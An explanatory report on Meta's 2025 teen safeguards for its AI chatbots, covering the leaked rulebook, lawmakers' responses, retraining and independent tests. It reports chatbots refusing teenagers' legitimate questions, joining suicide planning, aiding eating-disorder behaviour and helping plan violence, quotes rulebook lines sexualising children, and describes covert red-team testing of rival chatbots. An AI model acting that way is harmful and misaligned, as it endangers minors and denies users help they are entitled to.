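# Meta's 2025 Teen Safeguards and Parental Controls for AI Chatbots and Characters

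## Meta's internal chatbot rules and the response of lawmakers

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and has been building AI chatbots into them since 2023. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted the passages. Over the following months, it retrained its chatbots, limited which ones teenagers could use and promised parents new controls. Meanwhile, senators, state attorneys general and a federal regulator demanded to know how the rules had come about.

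Meta AI is the company's general-purpose assistant. People ask it for homework help, recipes or pictures, either in the four apps or in its own app. AI characters are chatbots that speak as a named persona. Meta made some of them, and users make others with a tool called AI Studio. The distinction matters because a teenager who loses access to the characters may still have the assistant.

Users under 18 get a Teen Account with protective settings on by default. Parents who want to see or control more have to link their own account to the teenager's, an optional arrangement that Meta calls supervision. Both depend on Meta knowing the user's age, so a fourteen-year-old who signs up with an adult's birth date gets an adult account unless Meta detects the false date.

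The rulebook applies at an earlier stage, when the chatbot is being made. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, after which it will produce almost anything. They then train it further on people's judgments of its answers. Staff or contractors mark sample answers as acceptable or not, or pick the better of two, and the training makes the favored kind of answer more likely. These raters follow a written standard so that thousands of separate judgments roughly agree. Listing an answer as acceptable does not instruct the chatbot to give it, but raters then have no grounds to mark it down, so the training does nothing to remove it.

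### The April 2025 tests

In April 2025, months before anyone outside Meta saw its internal chatbot rules, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook had taken part in sexually explicit discussions and role-play with accounts registered to minors. It also reported that some of the personas depicted minors. In Meta's reply, which Axios carried in *Mixed messages on AI for teens*, spokesman Andy Stone estimated that sexual content made up less than 0.02% of the responses Meta AI and AI Studio chatbots sent to users under 18 over a 30-day period.

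Meta's own estimate of just under 0.02% is the share of responses that were sexual, or almost 200 in every million. Estimating the number of children affected would require the total number of responses and some idea of how they were spread over users. The figure also depends on what Meta counted as sexual. If the people counting used anything like the rulebook that came to light in August, they may have left out "romantic or sensual" answers, though public information isn't enough to tell.

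Stone told Axios that Meta had made several changes in response to the Journal's report. Users could no longer create AI characters under 18 or instruct a character to act as if it were under 18. These restrictions dealt with the character's age, but the user's age was a separate problem, which Meta's rulebook covered in some detail.

### The Content Risk Standards

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behavior when building and training the Meta AI assistant and the other chatbots on the company's apps. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

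The standards allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child in terms that show the child's attractiveness, such as "your youthful form is a work of art". In another example, a chatbot could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". The standards did not allow chatbots to describe a child under 13 in terms indicating that the child was sexually desirable.

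Thirteen is also the minimum age for an account on Meta's social apps, so the one explicit limit Horwitz quoted on describing children's bodies covered only children too young to have an account. None of the quoted passages sets a matching limit for the 13- to 17-year-olds who hold Teen Accounts. The 200-page document may set one elsewhere, but Reuters published only a handful of excerpts and Meta has not released the rest.

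On other subjects, the document also gave a general rule followed by examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses. Meta AI could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice in words like "I recommend", but it could write a false article about a living person's health if it added that the content was untrue. The document prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Under that exception, the assistant could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. For the image request "kids fighting", the document allowed a picture of a boy punching a girl in the face but not a realistic picture of one small girl impaling another. Evelyn Douek, who studies content rules at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz that a platform letting a user post troubling material is different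 from a platform producing it. She considered the legal question unsettled.

The document included a caveat that its standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" outputs. That is a fair description, since such a document sets a minimum standard, and Meta's staff could permit a chatbot to compliment an eight-year-old's body without wanting it to do so. But the caveat is a weak defense, because a rater applying the standards would pass any response that met the minimum.

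### Whether the passages were an error

Stone told Horwitz that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". According to Stone, those policies prohibit sexualized role-play between adults and minors and content that sexualizes children. Meta had removed the passages earlier that month, after Reuters sent its questions. Stone acknowledged that the company's enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta left other passages that Reuters had flagged unchanged and declined to share the revised document.

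Nobody disputes that the passages were "erroneous" in the sense of being wrong, but the reported sign-off by three departments makes it harder to believe that they got in by accident. In Meta's defense, approving 200 pages doesn't prove that the approvers read every example, and somebody could have added examples after the review. Reuters also took the list of approvers from the document, not from the approvers themselves. Still, the quoted passages don't look accidental. They include a general permission, sample sentences showing what was allowed, and a limit at a stated age with its own sample sentence, so somebody had thought about where compliments to a child should stop.

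The phrase "inconsistent with our policies" causes a further difficulty. On Stone's account Meta had a policy that forbade these conversations, and at the same time a working standard that allowed them, and the working standard was the one written for the people who trained the chatbots. Some of what Stone called inconsistent enforcement may then have been quite faithful enforcement of the wrong text. Dated drafts, with the names of whoever proposed and approved each change, would show which of these accounts is right. (Later court filings about decisions by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, concern the AI characters and belong to the events of 2026.)

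### The letters of August 2025

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, asked for those drafts on 15 August 2025, the day after the Reuters report. Hawley chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, and the letter to Zuckerberg opened an investigation. It was to find out whether Meta's generative AI made it possible to exploit or deceive children, or to harm them in other criminal ways, and whether the company had given regulators or the public a false picture of its safeguards. Hawley wanted to learn who approved the policies, how long they were in effect, and what Meta had done to stop the conduct. Meta was to preserve its records and to produce five classes of documents by 19 September:

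- every draft, redline and final version of the Content Risk Standards, with regional variants and the policies that came before and after;
- a list of the products the standards governed, along with enforcement playbooks, filter specifications and age controls, including what Meta does when it does not know a user's age;
- safety reviews, red-team reports (records of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and incident logs that mention minors, sexual role-play, self-harm and similar risks;
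- drafts and statements to users, advertisers, app stores, regulators and Congress about the safety of minors and the limits on medical advice;
- documents showing who decided to remove or revise parts of the standards, when and why, and what then changed in the products.

The request about unknown ages is perhaps the most pointed of these, because a rule about minors does little to protect a minor whom Meta has recorded as an adult.

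Four days later, ten U.S. senators wrote to Zuckerberg with eleven questions, due on 1 September 2025. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, led the letter, and Hawley signed it. In several of the questions, the senators asked Meta to promise that its chatbots would not attempt romantic relationships with children, that disclosures would make it clearer to children that a persona is not a real human, that it would not target advertising at users under 18, and that it would put more money and staff into research on children's cognitive and emotional development. They also asked which teams had to approve the original policies for users under 18, what had changed in 2025, how long Meta thought a minor should spend with a chatbot, and whether it had a protocol for referring children at risk of self-harm.

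One question, about how safety work related to time to market, came from a companion Reuters story. The story reported that Meta's leadership had grown impatient with product managers for "moving too cautiously" and for safety measures that made the chatbots "boring". The U.S. Senate group also complained that it was unclear what Meta's revisions covered and whether they applied to violent and false content. Stone had partly answered this by telling Reuters that the other flagged passages had not changed.

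On 25 August, the attorneys general of 42 states and two US territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Character Technologies, using Meta's rulebook as their main example. In the Tennessee Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, one of the group's four leaders, distinguished an algorithm that goes astray, which can be fixed, from people who adopt guidelines authorizing the behavior. That distinction is central to the case against Meta. The letter closed by warning the companies that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it". The National Association of Attorneys General, which published the list of signatories, noted that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action. Meta and attorneys general later reached an agreement in 2026.

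Some of the officials' wording went beyond the rulebook passages that Reuters quoted, though the differences do not make those passages much better. The Tennessee Attorney General's office announced that Meta had approved "sexualized roleplay with children as young as eight". In the quoted passages, the eight-year-old appears in an example of a compliment. The permission for romantic role-play concerned children in general, and the words "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay", which the attorneys general put in quotation marks, are the reporter's summary. Hawley combined two separate sample sentences into one remark about an eight-year-old's body.

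Texas did not sign, but its attorney general, Ken Paxton, had started investigating Meta AI Studio and Character.AI on 18 August on different grounds. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that he was looking at possible breaches of state privacy law and at chatbots that misled children by posing as mental health services. It also reported that Brazilian authorities had given Meta 72 hours from 15 August to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas.

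### The demands of September 2025

Meta announced its interim safeguards for teenagers on 29 August 2025. They did not satisfy Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who wrote to Meta on 8 September to ask that it stop minors from using its AI chatbots until it could show that they did not put children's privacy and safety at risk. Markey had made the same request in September 2023. Kevin Martin, then Meta's vice president for North America policy, replied that October that it was "imperative" to build models on data from teens as well as adults. According to Markey, Martin did not answer a question about whether Meta had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on younger users. Markey concluded that Meta was either hiding such research or not doing it.

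Markey also asked for a copy of the Content Risk Standards and an account of how they worked in practice, both by 29 September. He wanted to know how examples got into the document and who approved them, whether the testers who try to break the chatbots had access to it, and whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation if the user said they were under 13. Outsiders would need these answers to judge how much the offending passages affected what the chatbots did. Reuters had established that the standards governed how the chatbots were built and trained, but not how closely the raters followed them.

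That same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the US consumer protection agency, voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, and handle personal information from conversations. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to report on their business, something a senator's letter alone cannot do. It described the inquiry as a study without a specific law enforcement purpose, and the orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The announcement gave no date for publishing results.

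Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing in mid-September at which three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children. Zuckerberg declined an invitation to testify, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). On 18 September Hawley widened the investigation to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap. He also sent Meta a new request, due on 17 October.

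The new request to Meta had a 14-item annex that focused more on numbers and internal research than on the rulebook. Hawley (2025) asked for every safety test of the chatbots' effects on children and teens, and for any study that the company had suppressed, delayed or dropped. He asked Meta to identify the design features meant to increase engagement and explain how it had weighed them against risks to children. He also requested a list of every instance in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to block, content on self-harm, eating disorders or sexual interaction with young users. Hawley wanted the number of users under 18 and their average hours of use, with the hours between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. counted separately. He also asked how often someone had registered with a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it within the hour to one that made them over 13. The answers would have supplied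 the missing context for the 0.02% figure from April.

The public letters and releases do not show whether Meta answered, because they all predate the deadlines they set. On 18 September, Senator Josh Hawley's office said Meta's first batch of documents was due the next day. The office's April 2026 announcement about Hawley's chatbot bill cited no documents or findings from the Meta investigation, though a short press release about a vote would not be expected to include them. The questions of who approved the passages and how long they were in force therefore remain about as open as they were after Reuters' reporting.

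### The GUARD Act

The Senate's interest led to a bill, the *GUARD Act* (2025), which Hawley introduced on 28 October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, as first co-sponsor. The original version would have required every user of nearly any AI chatbot to open an account and prove their age by something stronger than typing in a birth date. It would have barred minors from "AI companions", meaning chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Chatbots would have had to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. The bill would also have made it a crime to make a chatbot available while knowing of, or recklessly disregarding, a risk that it would solicit minors into sexually explicit conduct, with a fine of up to $100,000 per offense.

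The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version of the GUARD Act 22–0 on 30 April 2026. In *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley told Fox News that the vote came despite a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates had also criticized the bill's language as too broad, The Record noted in *Senate Judiciary advances bill*.

The committee narrowed the GUARD Act so that accounts and age checks apply only to AI companions, a change that matters a great deal for Meta. It also changed the definition of a companion, which is now a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and meets one of two further conditions. Either it shows persistent affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or it presents a persistent persona and holds itself out as a sentient being, a fictional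 character or a social entity. Many of Meta's AI characters would seem to fit this definition clearly. The Meta AI assistant is a harder case. The original bill would have required an age check for everyone who used it. Under the amended bill, a teenager could keep using it for homework without a check, and a court might have to decide whether an assistant that responds warmly to a teenager's confidences has become a companion.

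The maximum criminal fine rose to $250,000 per offense. The criminal provisions would probably not have covered the rulebook's best-known examples. They apply to "sexually explicit conduct", which federal law defines narrowly, or to obscene material, and a compliment about a child's "youthful form" is neither. The ban on companions for minors would be more relevant to these examples because it applies to the relationship, regardless of what the chatbot says.

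Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote on the GUARD Act, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The U.S. Congress's record shows that the amended bill went to the full Senate on 11 May 2026 with 19 co-sponsors from both parties. It still needed to pass the Senate and then the House. The bill also has rivals. Law360, in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, reported that a Senate committee had advanced four other proposals on children's online safety, some of which touched on chatbots, and that these were likely to conflict with a package that the House had already passed and several senators called "toothless".

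By September 2026, the GUARD Act's sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, were pushing most publicly for a separate bill, which would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not take up anything on AI before a recess lasting past the November election. If the GUARD Act has not become law when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

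## The interim retraining of August 2025 and what tests found

On 29 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway told the news site TechCrunch that the company was training its chatbots to stop engaging with teenagers on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and potentially inappropriate romance, and to guide them to "expert resources" instead. Meta would also limit teenagers "for now" to AI characters that promote education and creativity. This ruled out user-made characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl".

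Otway conceded more than Andy Stone had two weeks earlier, when Stone called the rulebook's passages on children inconsistent with Meta's policies. *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Otway acknowledged the chatbots had been able to discuss all four topics with teens in ways Meta had deemed appropriate, and that Meta now recognized this as a mistake. That account implies the policy itself was wrong. "Mistake" is Zeff's paraphrase, though, and Otway's statement in Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm* was less contrite. In it, Otway said Meta had built in protections for teens "from the start" and was adding guardrails as "an extra precaution". The two statements are compatible if the old protections meant answering messages on these topics carefully and the new ones mean not discussing the topics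 at all.

TechCrunch updated its story the same morning to note that the changes were interim. Stone told Reuters by email that the steps were temporary, that Meta was already rolling them out, and that it would adjust them while it developed longer-term measures, as Singh reported in *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*. Engadget added that the rollout would take a few weeks and cover teens using Meta AI in English-speaking countries. Teens in other countries apparently had to wait.

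Meta did not explain its training method, give a completion date or publish any test results from before or after the change. Otway also declined to say how many of the chatbots' users were minors. Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Data* (2026) reports that an estimated 28% of minors have used Meta AI, compared with 78% for ChatGPT. The Meta AI figure includes anyone who tried it once, so it is a poor guide to how many teenagers the retraining affected.

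### How retraining and access limits work

To retrain a chatbot on a sensitive topic, raters typically score sample answers as they did in earlier training, but now favor replies that redirect the user. This gives the model a strong tendency to redirect, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Its response to a new message depends largely on how closely the message resembles those in its training. A teenager who writes "I want to kill myself" will probably get a hotline number, but one who mentions enjoying a new laxative may not, because many harmless messages look similar.

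Long conversations are even harder. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told a Senate subcommittee that safety instructions drop out of a chatbot's working memory as the conversation grows (Torney, 2025, *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*). He was describing instructions that a company places before the conversation. Retraining changes the model itself, so its effects don't drop out this way. But after an hour of friendly messages, the model still has a lot of text to stay consistent with, and if most of its training examples were short, it has had little practice at breaking off a long conversation.

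An access limit doesn't depend on what a user writes, so if Meta removes "Step Mom" from a teenager's account, rephrasing a prompt won't bring it back. But a teenager who gives a false birth date keeps access to every character. False dates are probably common, since Education Week reports that 47% of minors use apps, websites and platforms despite being under the required age of 13. A false date also defeats the retraining, because Meta promised the new behavior only for teens. The access limit also left teenagers with the Meta AI assistant.

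The retraining also has a drawback when it works. Some teenagers will tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts before they tell any person, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject may feel like another rejection. The argument for redirecting them is that a chatbot can't judge how much danger someone is in, call anyone or check on them the next day, and a sympathetic conversation may delay their telling an adult. Much depends on the wording. A reply that takes the message seriously, gives a crisis line and helps the teenager think of someone to call is very different from a flat refusal, and Meta's promise of "expert resources" could cover replies of quite different quality. None of the tests of Meta AI measured what teenagers do after either kind of reply, which is the evidence that would settle the argument.

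### Tests before the retraining

Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, published its own tests of Meta AI on 28 August, the day before Meta's announcement. It ran the tests with clinicians from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab over about two months, using nine accounts registered to teenagers to talk with both the assistant and the AI characters. The results serve as a baseline because the tests took place before the retraining.

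The worst examples concerned suicide. In one conversation, the chatbot joined in planning a suicide and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1200*, asked "Do you want to do it together?" In others, testers said outright that they were harming themselves, and the chatbots offered no crisis resources. The chatbots also helped plan a crash diet, and one character gave weight-loss advice to a user who reported a dangerously low weight.

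Meta AI's memory feature, which keeps notes about a user to personalize later chats, made the eating-disorder conversations worse. According to Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, it saved notes about one tester's hunger and her progressively lower weight goals and kept bringing them up, but did not save that she loved her sister or liked history class.

AI characters took part in role-play about drug use and sometimes started it. They posed as real teenagers, and one told a tester it had seen her in the hallway. When testers used racial slurs or praised the Holocaust, the chatbots went along with it. None of this fell under the four topics Meta named a day later.

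The testers found that the chatbots filtered sexual content for teen accounts much better than before Meta's earlier fixes, although they didn't always block explicit role-play. They also missed a tester's description of being groomed by a teacher, which contained little of the explicit language that filters usually catch. This is fairly good evidence that Meta could reduce a problem when it worked on it, and that the improvement was greatest where the language was explicit.

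Common Sense Media (2025) reported that the chatbots also often refused teenagers' legitimate questions about friendships, growing up or emotional support, with replies along the lines of "Sorry, I can't help". A filter that reacts to sensitive words would produce both errors, blocking a frank question about puberty and letting through a dangerous diet described in cheerful terms. Common Sense Media asked Meta to replace keyword filters with systems that take context into account. It also asked Meta to bar everyone under 18 from Meta AI until it had rebuilt the safety systems, and started a petition to keep children off the companions.

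The published assessment gives examples but no failure rates, so readers can't tell how often a typical failure happened. Torney later said that when prompts clearly contained self-harm or suicide content, only about one conversation in five led to an appropriate crisis response, but did not say how many conversations that was based on. Still, a result that low is hard to attribute to a few unlucky chats. Common Sense Media was also campaigning against the product it was testing, which is a reason for some caution, but The Washington Post reviewed the testing and, according to Torney, independently corroborated many of the results.

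### The first weeks after the announcement

In early September 2025, about a week after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, Meta said it was "now blocking" its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teens, according to Value The Markets' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots*. On 12 September, Common Sense Media tested Meta AI again. A tester using a 14-year-old's account praised a laxative a friend had recommended. Meta AI replied that it was glad the laxative was working and suggested seeing a healthcare provider if digestive problems continued. It also called it nice that the tester was telling friends about the laxative.

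Torney presented this exchange to the Senate subcommittee four days later as proof that Meta's guardrails "simply don't work". One example isn't enough to show that. The rollout was to take a few weeks, so the account may not have had the new version yet. The tester also never mentioned weight or food, and many adults would have missed the hint. But "now blocking" evidently overstated what Meta had done by then, at least for disordered eating described indirectly.

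### The November 2025 assessment

Common Sense Media and the Stanford lab published a broader study on 20 November 2025, comparing Meta AI with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that researchers spent four months on the study and had thousands of exchanges with the chatbots. The researchers used teen accounts where a company offered them and turned on parental controls where available. Claude had no teen protections because Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18.

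The psychiatrists wrote scenarios for 13 mental health conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis, based on patients they had treated. In single-turn tests, the tester sent one clear message and judged one reply. In multi-turn tests, the tester revealed symptoms gradually over a longer conversation, which is closer to how teenagers talk. The researchers judged whether the chatbot noticed a possible danger and took reasonable steps to prevent harm.

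All four chatbots had improved significantly on explicit statements about suicide and self-harm. In short exchanges they generally took the statement seriously, gave a crisis line and encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult. In longer conversations they missed warning signs, got distracted and gave progressively worse advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) compares the short-exchange results to having learned the answers to a test, which is roughly what one would expect from training on obvious examples.

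Meta AI did worst of the four. When a tester admitted to sometimes vomiting after meals, it correctly replied that this could be a sign of disordered eating. But after the tester blamed an upset stomach, it dropped the subject and suggested seeing a healthcare provider about that instead. When another tester described hearing the voice of God from shadows, Meta AI asked how these conversations influenced the tester's conservation work, and later discussed patents for the tester's imaginary invention. It encouraged a third tester, who showed signs of severe ADHD and wanted to leave school for a semester, and asked where the tester would go first.

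Only the conversation about vomiting counts against the retraining, because Meta's August promise covered eating disorders but did not mention psychosis or ADHD. The failures on those two conditions show how narrow the promise was. The researchers ranked the chatbots on clinical judgment and illustrated the ranking with sample conversations, which leaves unclear how far Meta AI trailed the others.

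They also noticed that every chatbot except ChatGPT said it didn't know the user's age, even when the user had given it at registration. This could be serious for Meta, because the chatbot behavior it promised applies only to teens. But a chatbot's description of its own knowledge isn't reliable, and Meta could apply teen rules through a separate system without giving the model the user's age.

### Whether the tests came too early

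Meta replied that Common Sense Media had run its test "before we introduced important updates to make AI safer for teens". In the fuller statement carried by Harrison Dupré, in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*, a spokesperson added that Meta trains its AIs not to have "age-inappropriate discussions" of self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teens. In August the company had promised that they would not engage on these topics at all. (The qualifier matches the wording Meta adopted in October.)

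The spokesperson did not name the updates, and the researchers did not date their Meta AI conversations, so the reply can only be checked indirectly. The researchers tested for four months before a November release, so they began around July. They used a version of ChatGPT's guidelines published on 27 October, so testing continued until at least that day. Meta therefore made its August changes fairly early in the study.

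If Meta meant those changes, its reply is probably wrong. In the tests published in August, Meta AI usually failed to respond properly to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm. In the November study, it generally handled them well in short exchanges. The simplest explanation is that the researchers tested it after at least part of the retraining, and that the retraining had helped. If Meta meant changes made in mid-October or later, the reply could be true, since the researchers may have finished testing Meta AI before they tested the newest ChatGPT. In that case, the study still shows how the August safeguards performed during some of the weeks when they were teenagers' main protection.

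### Meta's tests of rival chatbots

Meta could have produced much better numbers. In June 2026, WIRED reported that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project called Cannes had posed as under-18s to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. They set up dummy accounts, sent prompts and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. The project was still active on 21 April 2026.

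WIRED examined one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. These are essentially the four topics of the August announcement. Many of the prompts were written as if by a child in crisis, such as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills.

Meta called the work responsible and standard in the industry, and denied training its own models on the replies. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said a months-long project with fake child accounts was not standard and that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive practices. None of the three companies had agreed to the tests, and their terms of service forbid such testing. Ticong (2026) also recounted in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that some contractors were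 disturbed by what they had to write and read.

A good argument for secret testing is that a company that knows about a test can prepare for it. Common Sense Media didn't ask Meta's permission either, but it published what it found. An internal document from Covalen, the firm that managed the contractors, described the project as producing data for "model comparison and compliance". A comparison would normally include Meta's own chatbots, so Meta may well have known how they handled the same prompts in the month it announced the retraining. Meta has not published any such results.

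### Tests published in 2026

The clearest figures for Meta AI on teen accounts come from a test of whether ten popular chatbots would help teenagers plan violence, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran with CNN. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the US and Ireland and tested 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. They ran the tests in November and December 2025, after Meta's August changes should have reached both countries, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

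Meta AI assisted in 97% of its responses. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports more than 700 responses across the ten chatbots, so if each gave about the same number, Meta AI failed to help in only about two of 70. Perplexity helped every time, and the average for all ten was roughly 75%. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and that Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of responses. Meta said it had since taken steps to address the problem.

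The August retraining didn't cover violence, so the 97% figure doesn't measure its effect. The figure does show that Meta's teen protections still had a very large gap three months later. A chatbot of the time could do much better, as Claude did without special training for teenagers.

No independent group appears to have repeated the suicide, self-harm and eating-disorder tests on Meta AI in 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which was set up with some funding from companies whose products it tests, still listed Meta AI as an "Unacceptable Risk" that year, based on the older assessment. In October 2026, the institute published a before-and-after test of ChatGPT's new teen mode, using more than 4,000 prompts. The mode reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but ChatGPT sent no alerts to parents when testers discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen parent-linked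 accounts. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* also found that some protections had become worse since the launch. Meta's statement that it had updated its chatbots since the November study is therefore weak evidence that they would now pass.

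## The parental controls announced in October 2025 and how they were received

On 17 October 2025, seven weeks after announcing the interim safeguards, Meta promised parents three new controls over how teenagers use its chatbots. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang (2025) wrote that the company was still building them. They expected the controls to start reaching Instagram early in 2026, first in English in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

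### The three promised controls

Parents would be able to switch off all of a teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, but not the Meta AI assistant, which Mosseri and Wang said would remain available for "helpful information and educational opportunities", with default protections. Common Sense Media had rated Meta AI unacceptably risky for teens in both assistant and companion modes, so by its assessment the switch would remove only part of the risk.

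Parents who did not want to turn off every character could block individual ones, but this took more work because they had to find out what each character was like. A name such as "Step Mom" is a fairly clear warning, but a character with an ordinary name could also behave badly.

Parents would also see the topics their teenager discussed with AI characters and with the assistant, but not the messages. This was the only new control that covered the assistant. Its value depends on how specific the topics are, and Mosseri and Wang did not say. A label like "health" could cover a biology assignment or a question about laxatives. A more specific label would help a worried parent, but it could also reveal something a teenager had good reason to keep private, such as questions about sexuality.

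Mosseri and Wang did not promise to alert parents when a teenager seemed to be in danger. Magid (2025) wrote in *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* that OpenAI was already introducing such alerts for ChatGPT.

The announcement also listed protections that Meta said it already applied. Its chatbots followed rules on sensitive topics, and teenagers could use only a limited group of characters focused on subjects like education, sports and hobbies. Parents could see whether a teenager was chatting with AI characters, and could limit app use to as little as 15 minutes a day. That limit included time with chatbots but could not be set for chatbots alone. Meta also used age prediction to apply the protections to suspected teenagers who claimed to be adults. Some coverage confused these existing protections with the new ones. ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental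 Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry* presented the topic rules, the limited characters and the 15-minute setting as new.

### The change in wording since August

In August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to engage with teenagers on self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and to guide them to expert resources. In October, Mosseri and Wang wrote that AI characters were designed not to engage in "age-inappropriate discussions" of these subjects, or in conversations that encourage, promote or enable them. Meta's AIs would direct teenagers to experts or other support "when appropriate".

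The August wording ruled out any conversation beyond a referral, but the October wording permits whatever discussion Meta considers suitable for a teenager. A chatbot could explain the warning signs of an eating disorder to a student writing a health report, or suggest how to support a friend who self-harms. It could presumably also talk with teenagers about their own suicidal thoughts, as long as it did not encourage those thoughts. Because referrals now come only "when appropriate", some of these conversations could end without one.

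The newer rule may well be better for teenagers than a flat refusal, but it is much harder to check. A transcript of a chatbot discussing purging with a 14-year-old would have been enough to show a failure under the August wording, but under the October wording Meta can reply that the discussion was age-appropriate. Meta had already declined to share its revised Content Risk Standards, which might show what it considers age-appropriate.

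Mosseri and Wang did not mention the earlier wording, and Meta does not appear to have explained the difference. Perhaps the company relaxed a temporary ban once it had a more precise replacement, or perhaps the training never changed and the August statement oversimplified it.

### The 13+ standard

On 14 October, three days before it announced the parental controls, Meta gave "age-inappropriate" a rough meaning. *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) introduced a default setting for Teen Accounts modeled on film ratings. Most of the changes concerned posts. Instagram would hide or stop recommending more posts with strong language, risky stunts or marijuana paraphernalia, and teenagers could not loosen the setting without a parent's permission. One sentence applied the idea to AIs, which should not give responses that "would feel out of place" in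 a film rated for ages 13 and up. Parents could also choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, which would further restrict AI conversations from 2026.

Parents are familiar with film ratings, but a rating is hard to apply to a conversation. Raters watch a finished film, and every viewer sees that same film. A chatbot writes each reply during the conversation, partly in response to what the teenager says, so nobody can review the conversation in advance. Meta can only train the model toward the standard and filter its output.

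The chatbot also talks to the teenager directly. One film character can declare love to another without being inappropriate for young viewers, but the same words from a chatbot to a 13-year-old are a romantic approach to a child. The rulebook's example "your youthful form is a work of art" contains no nudity, violence or strong language, but is objectionable because it would be said to a child.

Film ratings also do not measure whether advice is safe. Meta AI's friendly reply about the laxative in September contained nothing that would normally affect a film's rating, so a chatbot could consistently meet the 13+ standard and still give a teenager dangerous advice.

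Meta's evidence for the standard covered Instagram content but not what the chatbots say. The company said parents had submitted more than three million ratings of Instagram content, and that in a sample of recommended posts, fewer than 2% were considered inappropriate for teens by most parents. That figure would not include a post that 40% of parents objected to. In June 2026, SecurityBrief reported on a test that Meta had commissioned from the company Alice, which found 68% less mature content on Instagram's default teen setting than on a leading competitor.

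### The film association's objection

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which runs the US film rating system and owns the "PG-13" trademark, objected on the day Meta announced the standard. Meta had originally described its teen content settings and AI responses as "guided by" PG-13 ratings. On 28 October, the MPA sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter. *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that the letter demanded that Meta stop associating its AI tools, as well as Teen Accounts, with film ratings.

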